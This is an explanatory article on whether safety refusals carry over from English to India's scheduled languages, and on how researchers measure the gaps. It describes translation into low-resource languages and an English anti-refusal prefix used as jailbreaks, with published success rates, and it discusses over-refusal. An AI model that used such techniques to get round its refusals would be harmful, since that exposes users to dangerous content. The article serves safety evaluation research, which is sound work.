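# Cross-lingual transfer of refusal behavior to the scheduled languages of India

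## Refusal training and India's scheduled languages

Companies train large language models, the programs that write a chatbot's replies, to refuse certain requests, such as for help with building a weapon or defrauding a pensioner. Most of the examples in that training are in English, but users also write to chatbots in many other languages, including the 22 scheduled languages listed in the Eighth Schedule of India's Constitution. Only testing can show how far refusal carries over from English to those 22 languages, and the results may differ between models and between languages.

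### How a chat model comes to refuse

Developers usually build a chat model in three stages. The first, pretraining, uses nearly all of the text and most of the computing time. The developer gathers a very large body of text, much of it from the web, splits it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and has the model predict each token from those before it. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. This procedure doesn't distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given. After a question about poisons, it may produce an answer, more questions or a forum moderator's warning, depending on what tends to follow such questions in its training text.

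Instruction tuning turns this model, which only continues text, into something like an assistant. People write pairs of requests and good replies, or have another model generate them, and the developer trains the model further to predict the replies. Some pairs consist of a harmful request and a refusal. These pairs are safety data, meaning training examples that teach a model which requests to refuse and how.

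Preference training uses comparisons. The model produces two replies to one request, and an annotator, human or machine, marks the better one. When the request is harmful, a refusal should beat a harmful answer, so these comparisons are safety data too. In the classic version the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply y to a request x a score r(x, y). The developer chooses its weights so that the probability of an annotator preferring reply A to reply B comes as close as possible to

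σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If a refusal scores two points above a harmful answer, the formula gives a probability of about 88% that the annotator prefers the refusal. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chat model towards replies with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the instruction-tuned version. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, leaves out the reward model and adjusts the chat model from the comparisons themselves.

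The last two stages use far less text than pretraining. A model learns Tamil or Odia, and facts about poisons, mostly in pretraining, but it learns to refuse mostly from the examples in those last stages. It may therefore be able to answer a dangerous question in Tamil without having been trained on a single Tamil example of refusing one.

Many commercial chatbots also run separate filters, programs that scan requests or replies and block some of them. A blocked reply looks much like a refusal, but a filter has its own training data and language coverage, so a test run through a company's app may measure the model and the filter together.

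### Refusal in a language without safety data

Cross-lingual transfer means that a behavior trained in one language appears in another. There is good reason to expect some transfer, because a model uses the same weights for all its languages, and after pretraining its internal representations of an English sentence and its Hindi translation often overlap. When they do, a change to the weights that makes the model refuse the English sentence will also alter its response to the Hindi one.

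How much English safety training improves refusal in other languages is disputed, especially for languages with little text. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) sets out the disagreement. Some research reports that English preference training and reward models improve refusal across languages, but it remains unclear what the model has learned. It may have learned to recognise harm in any language, in which case translating a request should change little. Or it may have tied refusal to surface features of English requests, such as their syntax, which translation removes. A mixture is also possible, and a model might recognise harm well in Hindi but hardly at all in Santali. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, lists several factors that may affect transfer: how well pretraining represented the language, how much safety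 data exists in it, and how far its structure differs from that of the training languages.

Suppose a tester translates a harmful request into Maithili, a language of Bihar, and sends it to a chatbot. Refusal behavior has transferred successfully only if the chatbot refuses. It may instead give the harmful content, or fail to understand and answer some other question, repeat the request or produce broken sentences.

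A model that fails to understand a harmful request can appear safe. A garbled reply to a question in Maithili about poisoning someone does not help the person asking, but it is no evidence that safety training has transferred to Maithili, because the model might have garbled its reply to a request for a cooking recipe too. If the developer improves the model's Maithili without adding safety data, the next version may understand the harmful request and answer it.

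A model that refuses every request in Maithili, even one for a recipe, gets a perfect score on a test of harmful requests but is useless to Maithili speakers. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, and testers can detect it only by sending harmless requests too.

Researchers turn these outcomes into rates. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines, and interpreting it requires knowing whether the requests were harmful or harmless. The unsafe-response rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that give harmful content. The compliance rate is the share of requests that the model does not refuse, whether or not its answer is useful, so broken sentences count as compliance. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer when the tester wraps them in wording designed to get past refusal. A judge, which may be a person,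 a simple program or another language model, sorts the replies. The language gap is a model's unsafe-response rate (or refusal rate) in one language minus its rate in English on the same requests.

The unsafe response rate and the refusal rate can give readers quite different impressions of the same model. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests in English and gets 90 refusals and 10 harmful answers. The same 100 requests in Maithili produce 50 refusals, 20 harmful answers and 30 nonsensical replies. The unsafe response rate is then 10 percentage points higher in Maithili than in English, and the refusal rate is 40 points lower.

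### The 22 languages

The Eighth Schedule began with 14 languages in 1950. Parliament has since added others, most recently Bodo, Dogri, Maithili and Santali, through an amendment that took effect in January 2004. Listing is a legal status that obliges the government to help develop the language. It is a poor guide to the number of speakers, since the list includes Sanskrit, which fewer than 25,000 people call their mother tongue, but not Bhojpuri, which has more than 50 million mother-tongue speakers.

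The speaker numbers in the table come from the Office of the Registrar General, India's *Census of India 2011* (2018). They are old, but researchers still use them, for example in *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026), which tests models in six Indian languages. The scripts and the last column come from *IndicTrans2* (Gala, Chitale and colleagues, 2023), which presented the first machine-translation model to cover all 22 languages. The last column classifies each language's digital resources from 0 (extremely low) to 5 (high), on a scale that Joshi and colleagues introduced in 2020.

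| Language | Family | Script | Mother-tongue speakers in India, 2011 (millions) | Resource class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 528.3 | 5 |
| Bengali | Indo-Aryan | Bengali | 97.2 | 5 |
| Marathi | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 83.0 | 4 |
| Telugu | Dravidian | Telugu | 81.1 | 4 |
| Tamil | Dravidian | Tamil | 69.0 | 4 |
| Gujarati | Indo-Aryan | Gujarati | 55.5 | 4 |
| Urdu | Indo-Aryan | Perso-Arabic | 50.8 | 5 |
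| Kannada | Dravidian | Kannada | 43.7 | 5 |
| Odia | Indo-Aryan | Odia | 37.5 | 3 |
| Malayalam | Dravidian | Malayalam | 34.8 | 4 |
| Punjabi | Indo-Aryan | Gurmukhi | 33.1 | 3 |
| Assamese | Indo-Aryan | Bengali | 15.3 | 2 |
| Maithili | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 13.6 | 1 |
| Santali | Austroasiatic | Ol Chiki | 7.4 | 1 |
| Kashmiri | Indo-Aryan | Perso-Arabic, Devanagari | 6.8 | 1 |
| Nepali | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 2.9 | 2 |
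| Sindhi | Indo-Aryan | Perso-Arabic, Devanagari | 2.8 | 1 |
| Dogri | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 2.6 | 1 |
| Konkani | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 2.3 | 1 |
| Manipuri | Tibeto-Burman | Meitei, Bengali | 1.8 | 1 |
| Bodo | Tibeto-Burman | Devanagari | 1.5 | 1 |
| Sanskrit | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari | 0.02 | 2 |

Together these languages are the mother tongues of 96.7% of India's population. The census defines a mother tongue as the language a person's mother spoke to them in childhood, and enumerators were told to record whatever answer they were given. Officials then grouped the answers under larger headings, which matters most for Hindi. Of the 528 million people under that heading, 322 million named Hindi itself. The others named Bhojpuri, Rajasthani, Chhattisgarhi, Magahi and dozens more. A chatbot that refuses reliably in standard Hindi may not do so in all of these. The census figures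 also exclude second-language speakers and everyone abroad, so they understate how many people speak Bengali, Urdu and Nepali.

Languages from different families can share a script. Devanagari is the main script for eight of the scheduled languages and a second script for Kashmiri and Sindhi. Hindi and Bodo both use it, though they are unrelated. Many people also type Indian languages in Latin letters, producing what is called romanised text. *Aksharantar* (2022), a collection of word pairs for converting between scripts, describes this practice as popular. A model can therefore receive the same language in two or three scripts.

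A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few language-technology tools, however many people speak it. Hindi and Bengali have the most speakers and the most resources, but the link between the two is weaker further down the table. Maithili has 13.6 million speakers but is in class 1, while Sanskrit, which has about as many speakers as a small town has residents, is in the better-resourced class 2. The eight languages in class 1 have 38.6 million speakers between them, more than Odia has.

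The contrast is sharper in the pairs of English sentences and translations that Gala and colleagues assembled to train their translation model. The set has about 277,000 pairs for Sanskrit but about 24,000 for Santali, which has some 300 times as many speakers. The project's own translators had to write every Santali pair. Some of them did not know English well enough to work from it, so the team gave them a Bengali version. Tools were also scarce, and in 2023 Google Translate did not cover Bodo, Kashmiri or Santali. Anyone writing safety data in these languages, or testing a model in them, faces the same shortages.

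The classes are rough. Kannada gets a 5 and Malayalam a 4, although they have almost the same number of sentence pairs in the collection. The classes are good enough to tell Tamil from Santali, but a difference of one class should carry little weight.

### Who uses chatbots in India

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that more than 100 million people in India use its chatbot ChatGPT every week. Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business, told The Economic Times that by November India had more weekly users than any other country and that their number had doubled since January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). He gave no new total.

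These counts include people in India who write in any language, and many of them surely write in English. But the share who do not is likely to grow. Singh expects the next wave of users to depend on language and ease of access. In remarks reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *周活全球第一*, he said the company is concentrating on Hindi and the regional languages because most of India does not use English as its main language. ChatGPT use in India has also become less concentrated among the young. People aged 18 to 24 made up more than 52% of it in July 2024, and every older group has gained share since, as Khandelwal (2026) shows in *How do Indians use ChatGPT?* from OpenAI's data.

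Global models available in India include ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Some developers claim that their systems work in more than 20 or even more than 100 languages, as Bhatia and Vashistha (2026) note in *Can the bot really ‘speak your language’?*, a newspaper column that calls for better testing in Indian languages. Such claims are about whether a model can hold a conversation, not whether its developer used any safety data in, for example, Telugu.

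India also has its own models, which governments and companies often call "sovereign" AI. Bhatia and Vashistha point out that sovereign systems at times still rely on Western models or infrastructure. For example, the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI made Sarvam-M by further training Mistral Small, an openly available model from the French company Mistral AI. A developer who builds on an existing model can choose the safety data and its languages, but cannot change the mix of languages used in the original pretraining.

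## How an unsafe-response rate is measured in another language

A tester who wants to compare a chatbot's safety in Hindi and English sends it the same harmful requests in both languages and counts the harmful answers. If the chatbot gives N answers in one language and U of them contain harmful content, then

unsafe-response rate = U / N

language gap = unsafe-response rate in that language − unsafe-response rate in English

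If the chatbot also declines R out of M harmless requests, then

over-refusal rate = R / M

Getting U right is harder than doing the division, because each request goes through a translator, the chatbot and a judge before it can add to the count, and a mistake at any of these steps can create a false gap between languages or hide a real one. For example, a request might ask for instructions on hot-wiring a car, or starting it without the key.

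### Choosing and translating the request

Testers usually translate harmful requests from a published English test set. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which compares the available sets, lists XSafety and MultiJail as translations from English. Both include Bengali, and XSafety also includes Hindi. The Aya Red-teaming set contains harmful requests that people collected directly in eight languages, while LinguaSafe mixes native, translated and culturally adapted requests.

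Translating an English test set produces matched pairs of requests, which are needed to measure the gap between languages. But the translated requests cover only the harms chosen for the English set. A set with requests about American Social Security numbers may have none about Aadhaar, India's identity number. Native speakers can write requests about such local harms, and Bhatia and Vashistha call for native tests partly because translated ones keep a Western perspective. Native requests usually have no English counterpart, so if a model gives more harmful answers to them than to a separate English set, they may simply be harder to refuse. A tester could translate them into English to restore the comparison, but the English versions might contain translation errors.

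The English original can be faulty too. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a language model rated 45 of the 315 English requests in MultiJail (14%) as benign or mostly harmless. One of these asks how to prevent criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing it is over-refusal, but a test that assumes every request is harmful counts the refusal as a success.

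Mistranslation can change what a prompt asks for. In MultiJail, Zhang and colleagues found that a translator had turned hot-wiring a car into warming a car. The effect on the count of unsafe responses depends on the judge. A judge who reads only the answer sees harmless advice about engines and labels it safe, which hides a gap between languages if the model would have answered the real question. The same advice creates a gap if the judge counts anything short of a refusal as unsafe.

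To find such items, Zhang and colleagues borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. In their version, the probability that model j responds safely to request i in language L is

σ(αᵢ [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)])

where σ is again the logistic function. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. The request's difficulty in English is β, and γ is the difficulty that the language adds to all requests. What remains is τ, the extra difficulty of one particular request in one particular language. The factor α measures how sharply a request separates safe models from unsafe ones.

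Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. However, six of the 50 most extreme values involved severe mistranslations, including the warmed car, while only about two poor translations would be expected there by chance. Bad translation is therefore unlikely to explain an average gap over hundreds of requests, though it can easily produce some of the worst-looking individual failures.

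Human translators make these mistakes as well. MultiJail's translations were supposed to be the work of native speakers. When Zhang and colleagues had other native speakers rate 945 of them in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, the raters judged 40 to be poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, for a total of 11%. For XSafety, professionals proofread machine translations twice, and over 99% of a 10% sample passed inspection, according to *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026). These figures don't show which method is better, because the reviewers applied different standards.

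Many newer tests rely on machine translation with a light check. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used Google Translate, had annotators review 100 requests per language, and reports about 97% agreement. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) used the language model Claude Opus to translate 199 English requests into five Indian languages, and had native speakers check a small sample for accuracy and for whether the harmful intent was preserved. For Hindi, Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, *IndicSafeEval* (2026) gives semantic similarity scores, which estimate how close a translation is in meaning to its original. These scores may well fail to reflect the difference between hot-wiring a car and warming one, because both sentences are about getting a car going.

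An accurate translation of a harmful request can still seem less threatening than the original. Zhang and colleagues chose 30 requests with top translation scores but extreme values of τ, and asked native speakers what might be wrong with them. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. In five of those, the meaning was intact but the request seemed less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual than in English. Thirty requests are too few to show how common this is. Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation?*, similarly conclude from their own translated benchmark that some harms survive translation almost intact, while others are distorted or disappear.

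Errors also add up when translators work from translations. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test in which government AI institutes tried two openly available models in ten languages, including Telugu. Some of the Telugu requests were translated from Japanese through English, and a single native speaker corrected the machine's Telugu. When asked about a pupil at a Japanese school, one model misread the pupil's name, mistook the school for a "Bank High School" and refused on privacy grounds. The refusal counted in the model's favor even though the model had misunderstood the request.

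### Collecting the answer

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same Hindi request may get a refusal one time and instructions the next. Zhang and colleagues collected ten answers to each request at each model setting. Requests that got both safe and unsafe answers were more common in low-resource languages and least common in English. Collecting one answer per request still gives the right rate on average, but the estimate is noisier in low-resource languages, where the gap is in question. The joint test used one run in most languages, after repeated runs in English and Japanese had given fairly consistent results.

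The model may also reply in the wrong language. Vij and colleagues found that one of their models answered more than 75% of the Telugu requests in English.

The language of a reply can itself affect safety. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) sent models the same harmful English requests, each with the address of a web page that contained the requested help, and translated the page into Hindi, Chinese, Igbo or Swahili. The model had to answer either in English or in the language of the page. Across four commercial models, the share of harmful answers was 50.3% in English and 57.4% in the page's language, with Chinese and Hindi accounting for most of the increase. Both rates are high because every page offered harmful help. If the same effect holds in ordinary chats, a model that replies to Telugu requests in English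 may look safer than it would if it replied in Telugu.

### Labelling the answer

Someone must decide whether the reply about the car is harmful. People who read the language well are scarce and expensive to hire, so most testers use another language model as the judge. In IndicSafeEval, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores each answer on a five-point scale against a written policy. Nawal and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o with a five-point scale and counted a score of 3 or more as harmful. Raising that threshold to 4 would lower the unsafe-response rate even if the answers stayed the same.

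A judge can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. If the true unsafe-response rate is θ (unrelated to the θ above), the judge will report

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

a relationship set out in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

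Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers in English and 1,000 in Odia, and 100 in each language are harmful. In English, the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, so it flags 95 of the harmful answers and 45 of the 900 safe ones, for a measured unsafe-response rate of 14%. The judge handles Odia less well, so both figures are 80%. It flags 80 harmful answers and 180 safe ones, for a measured rate of 26%. The measured rates differ by 12 points, although the true rate is 10% in both languages.

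Judge error can also hide a gap. Suppose 10% of the English answers and 20% of the Odia answers are harmful. If the judge missed half of the harmful Odia answers and raised no false alarms, the measured Odia rate would be 10%, the same as the true English rate. A judge that is equally inaccurate in both languages makes the gap look smaller. If it correctly labeled 80% of harmful answers and 80% of harmless ones in each language, the measured rates would be 26% and 32%, a gap of 6 points instead of 10.

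A tester who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the estimate

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

which turns the 26% back into 10%. The two error rates have to come from a sample that people have labelled. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak judge. In the Odia example, taking the specificity to be 83% when it is really 80% would raise the corrected rate from 10% to 14%. A hundred hand-labelled safe answers pin the specificity down only to within about 8 points either way. Reusing a sample also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates elsewhere, so error rates from English answers are no basis for correcting Odia ones.

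Most studies report how often the judge agrees with a person rather than these two error rates. Raw agreement can mislead. If 95% of answers are safe, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with a careful reader 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The Odia judge matches the true label on 80% of answers. But 90% of the answers are safe and the judge labels 74% safe, so chance would give an agreement of 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.26 = 0.692. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.692) / (1 − 0.692), or 0.35. For the English judge, it is 0.76.

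If half of the Odia answers had been harmful, the same judge, no more accurate than before, would have had a kappa of 0.60. Kappas from samples with different shares of harmful answers are therefore hard to compare. Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge tends to miss harm or to raise false alarms, and a tester needs to know this to tell whether the judge has inflated a gap or hidden one.

### How reliable language-model judges are in Indian languages

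For Hindi, Nawal and colleagues had a native-speaking graduate student label 400 answers without knowing which model had written them. Other students did the same for English and Chinese. GPT-4o's score on the five-point scale matched the student's exactly in 78% of cases in Hindi, 81% in Chinese and 85% in English. Weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than large disagreements, was similar for the three languages, at 0.73 in Hindi, 0.75 in Chinese and 0.72 in English. Either the extra disagreements in Hindi were mostly near misses, or the samples differed in their mix of scores. Because each language had only one annotator, a strict or lenient student could also account for a few points of the difference in exact agreement.

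Zhang and colleagues report kappas of 0.80 to 0.83 between their judge, GPT-5.2, and two human evaluators on 300 answers in ten languages, only 30 of them in Bengali. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, reports a kappa of about 0.64 from a human audit.

In the joint test, the judge and the human annotator disagreed on 15.0% of Telugu answers, compared with at most 5% in English. A shortage of digital text can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese has plenty and its rate was 18.9%. Across languages, the most common cause of disagreement was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted. In one case, both models refused to help with a deceptive advertising campaign when asked in English, but one of them answered the Telugu version with step-by-step instructions followed by a short section on ethics. The judge passed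 that answer because of the ethics section, so relying on the judge alone would have hidden a real difference between the two languages. Vij and colleagues used the human label wherever the judge and annotator disagreed, but the Telugu labels came from one person, with no independent check.

Such checks are uncommon. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found only 33 papers that used language models as judges across several languages or in low-resource ones. It also found that researchers tend to trust the judges too much and commonly rely on a single judge model.

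### Judging the original answer or a translation

If the judge handles Hindi poorly, the tester can first translate the answer into English, the judge's best language. The judge then scores only the translation, which may omit the detail that made the answer dangerous or turn broken sentences into usable instructions.

Nawal and colleagues compared the two methods in four low-resource languages, none of them Indian. GPT-4o labelled each answer in the original language and again after machine translation into English, and the labels matched for 72.4% to 94.7% of answers across languages and experiments. Agreement was lowest for Igbo. When the requests were in Igbo, the share of answers labelled harmful rose from 46.6% in the original to 57.1% in translation. GPT-4o may have missed harm in the Igbo text, or the translation may have made the answers look more capable than they were, and only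 an Igbo speaker could determine which. Most of the disagreement concerned borderline answers. With a threshold of 4 instead of 3, the labels matched about 90% of the time or more in the Igbo and Swahili samples.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), the two methods gave similar scores for languages with a large or moderate amount of available text, but slightly different scores for Zulu. This suggests that the choice of method will matter little for Hindi and more for Santali or Bodo, although translation is also weakest for those two languages.

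The direction of a difference between two conditions may stay the same even when a change of method changes the measured rates. In the experiment on reply language, harmful answers rose by 7.1 points when GPT-4o judged the originals, 6.0 points when it judged English translations of the non-English answers, and 5.4 points when a newer model, GPT-5.5, was the judge. All three measurements showed a rise, but a tester who reports only one of them should not put much weight on its exact size.

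### Counting answers that are neither refusals nor harmful

Some answers, such as broken sentences, fit neither label. If F is the number of these failed answers, then

compliance rate = 1 − refusal rate = (U + F) / N

so the compliance rate exceeds the unsafe-response rate by F / N. In the invented Maithili test in the previous section, the 30 nonsensical replies out of 100 account for the whole difference between a gap of 40 points in compliance and one of 10 points in harmful answers. If the tester throws them out as invalid, the unsafe-response rate becomes 20 out of 70, or 29%, and the gap grows to 19 points.

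Studies differ in how they count failed answers. Zhang and colleagues treated invalid answers as missing, which made little difference because only 0.7% of answers were invalid. Nawal and colleagues counted empty answers as not harmful. In the joint test, the annotators added a "not applicable" label for edge cases, and the Telugu annotator noted that many answers were labeled "harmless" only because they were unrelated to the request. The safest course is to report refusals, harmful answers and failed answers separately, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

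How many answers fail depends heavily on the model. Nawal and colleagues used another language model to sort the answers that their judge had found not harmful. In four small open models, with 3 to 14 billion weights, 70% of these answers were refusals and 24% were failures when the requests were in English, compared with 48% and 50% when they were in Hindi. In the four commercial models, 92% of the answers to Hindi requests that were judged not harmful were refusals. No human checked this sorting, but the difference is large. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same problem in xAI's Grok models and found that only 2.2% of answers showed incomprehension, too few to change their results.

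Some requests test a model's ability in a language more than its safety. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) dropped requests for copyrighted text from a small multilingual test because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. Ability also affects the results for harmless requests. A garbled answer to a request for a recipe doesn't count as over-refusal, so a model can have an over-refusal rate of zero in Maithili even if its answers are useless.

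### Sampling error and paired tests

Even with perfect translation and a perfect judge, a limited number of requests leaves some uncertainty. Suppose a model refuses 80% of 199 harmful requests, the number in Evaluation Awareness Beyond English. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 199) = 0.056

or about 5.6 percentage points either way. The true refusal rate for requests of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 86%.

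Now suppose the model refuses 159 of the requests in English and 147 in Tamil, a gap of 6.0 points. Because the requests are parallel, only those with different outcomes in the two languages affect the gap. Some requests are so blatant that the model refuses them in any language, and some are so mild that it never does. Say the model refuses 16 only in English and 4 only in Tamil. The margin of error on the gap is then about 4.3 points. If the two sets of requests were unrelated, it would be about 8.3 points, and the tester couldn't rule out a gap of zero. If the model were equally likely to refuse in either language, the 20 requests with different outcomes would split like tosses of a fair coin, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would come up only about 1.2% of the time.

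*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such question-by-question comparisons between models, and the same reasoning applies to one model in two languages. According to the review in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), later work found that pairing can make a test several times more powerful, and that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small. Testers also have to avoid counting ten rewordings of the hot-wiring question as ten different questions, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others.

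Gaikwad's test shows how sampling error and judge error can both affect a measured rate. He dropped the copyright requests and sent the remaining 75 to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave no unsafe answers in English, seven in Hindi and eight in Bengali. On the 25 requests that came with some context, the Hindi rate was 20%, with a 95% interval of 9% to 39%. If the model were equally safe in English and Hindi, seven requests that failed in only one of the two languages would all fail in the same one only about 1.6% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the labels came from a small classifier, and no Hindi speaker checked them. If every answer had been safe, a classifier that wrongly flagged 9% of the Hindi answers and none of the English ones would also have produced about seven Hindi failures.

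## Refusal of plain harmful requests in English and Indian languages

A plain harmful request asks for dangerous help directly, without a cover story or other wording meant to avoid refusal. Researchers have tested models with such requests in English, Hindi and Bengali since 2023, and a 2026 study of four openly available models adds Tamil, Telugu and Kannada.

### Three tests from 2023

In October 2023, three teams reported that safety-trained models gave more harmful answers in other languages than in English. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) began with a pilot on ChatGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at the time. The team used Google Translate to translate 15 harmful requests into 30 languages, and grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. About 11% of the answers were unsafe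 in the ten best-represented languages, and about 55% in the ten that each make up less than 0.1% of the collection. Seven of those last ten are scheduled languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu. Hindi was in the middle group. The team published only group averages for the pilot, not figures for individual languages.

For the main test, MultiJail, the team added 300 requests and had people translate all 315 into nine languages, of which only Bengali is a scheduled language. ChatGPT gave harmful answers to two requests in English and 89 in Bengali, and GPT-4 to three in English and 40 in Bengali. The later audit of MultiJail found problems in 11% of the translations it sampled. At that rate, about 35 of the Bengali requests would be faulty, too few to explain ChatGPT's 87 extra harmful answers. Faulty translations could explain most of GPT-4's 37 extra harmful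 answers only if nearly all of them led to one, which is unlikely.

Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter harmful content as speakers of high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, that conclusion depends heavily on Bengali, in which 28.3% of responses were unsafe, compared with 7.9% in Swahili and 8.6% in Javanese, the other two languages in the low-resource group. Without Bengali, the group's average would have been 8.3%, below the medium-resource average of 11.3%. GPT-4's results fit the conclusion better, because its low-resource average without Bengali is still 8.9%, about twice its medium-resource average.

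The team also tested some open models, and their Bengali results show that a model can seem safe because it is unable to give a useful answer. Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful answers to only 1.3% of the Bengali requests, but 40.6% of its answers were irrelevant or incoherent. Vicuna, a model without specific safety training, gave harmful answers to 57.1% of the English requests and 23.5% of the Bengali ones. Because 74.6% of its Bengali answers were unusable, this language gap of −34 points does not show that Vicuna was much safer in Bengali.

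*All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, which has 2,800 items in each of ten languages, including Hindi and Bengali. Thirteen of its 14 categories come from a Chinese test set, so most of the English items are also translations, although XL-SafetyBench lists the whole set as translated from English. Seven categories consist of ordinary questions and remarks about topics such as crime, insults and privacy. Another is a multiple-choice test about physical dangers, and the other six use instructions or framings meant to mislead the model. The rates therefore cover more than plain requests.

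In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English requests from AdvBench into twelve languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated its answers back into English and labelled them by hand. They counted an answer as a failure if it engaged with the request and stayed on topic.

The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses in each of the three tests. A dash means the team did not report a result for that language and model.

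| Test | Model | English | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.6 | – | 28.3 |
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1.0 | – | 12.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1.0 | 18.3 | 37.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | PaLM 2 (Google) | 10.3 | 17.0 | 21.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 (Meta) | 14.6 | 36.5 | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Vicuna | 6.0 | 63.2 | 81.6 |
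| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 13.3 |

The two Bengali figures for GPT-4 are the most convincing in the table. Both teams tested the same version of the model with different requests, translators and judges, and got similar results, 12.7% and 13.3%.

Yong and colleagues' work is better known for a much higher number, an attack success rate of 79%. An attack counted as successful if the request drew an answer in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, none of which is a language of India. The success rate in Zulu alone was 53%, while GPT-4 refused 91.9% of the requests in Hindi and 80.8% in Bengali.

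A model that is safer than another in English is not always safer in other languages. In XSafety, ChatGPT gave unsafe responses much less often than PaLM 2 in English, but slightly more often in Hindi and much more often in Bengali.

Wang and colleagues based the XSafety figures on a weak judge, ChatGPT, which rated English translations of the answers as safe or unsafe. They later had two people label 250 answers per language from each of two models. The human labels lowered the unsafe-response rate for ChatGPT's Hindi answers from 13.6% to 9.3%, and the gap with English from 11.6 points to 7.0. For Llama 2, the gap changed little, from 23.7 points to 24.7. The team hired these annotators for their English, so they probably read translations of the Hindi answers. The check did not include Bengali.

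The judge also had only two labels, safe and unsafe, and so had no label for nonsensical answers. This may partly explain why Vicuna's unsafe-response rate in Bengali was 81.6% in XSafety but 23.5% in MultiJail, which had a separate label for unusable answers. The requests must also matter, since Vicuna's English rates differ widely too, at 6.0% in XSafety and 57.1% in MultiJail.

When Deng and colleagues put an English instruction designed to prevent refusals before each request, ChatGPT's unsafe-response rate rose to 72.1% in English and 83.2% in Bengali. The gap narrowed from 28 percentage points to 11 because the English rate rose more, so a small gap can mean that a model is unsafe in both languages.

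### Later tests of newer models

All of the models in these three tests are now old, and it is hard to say how far the gap has closed since. Gaikwad compares his results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with rates that others measured on GPT-4 in late 2023, and describes the remaining gap as what remains after two more years of multilingual safety training. But his Bengali rate of 10.7% (eight unsafe answers to 75 requests) is not far below GPT-4's 13%. With so few requests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. The models also come from different companies, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a small model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of better training.

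The change looks larger elsewhere. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested four languages of southern and eastern Africa and concluded that simply translating a single request has become mostly ineffective as a jailbreak.

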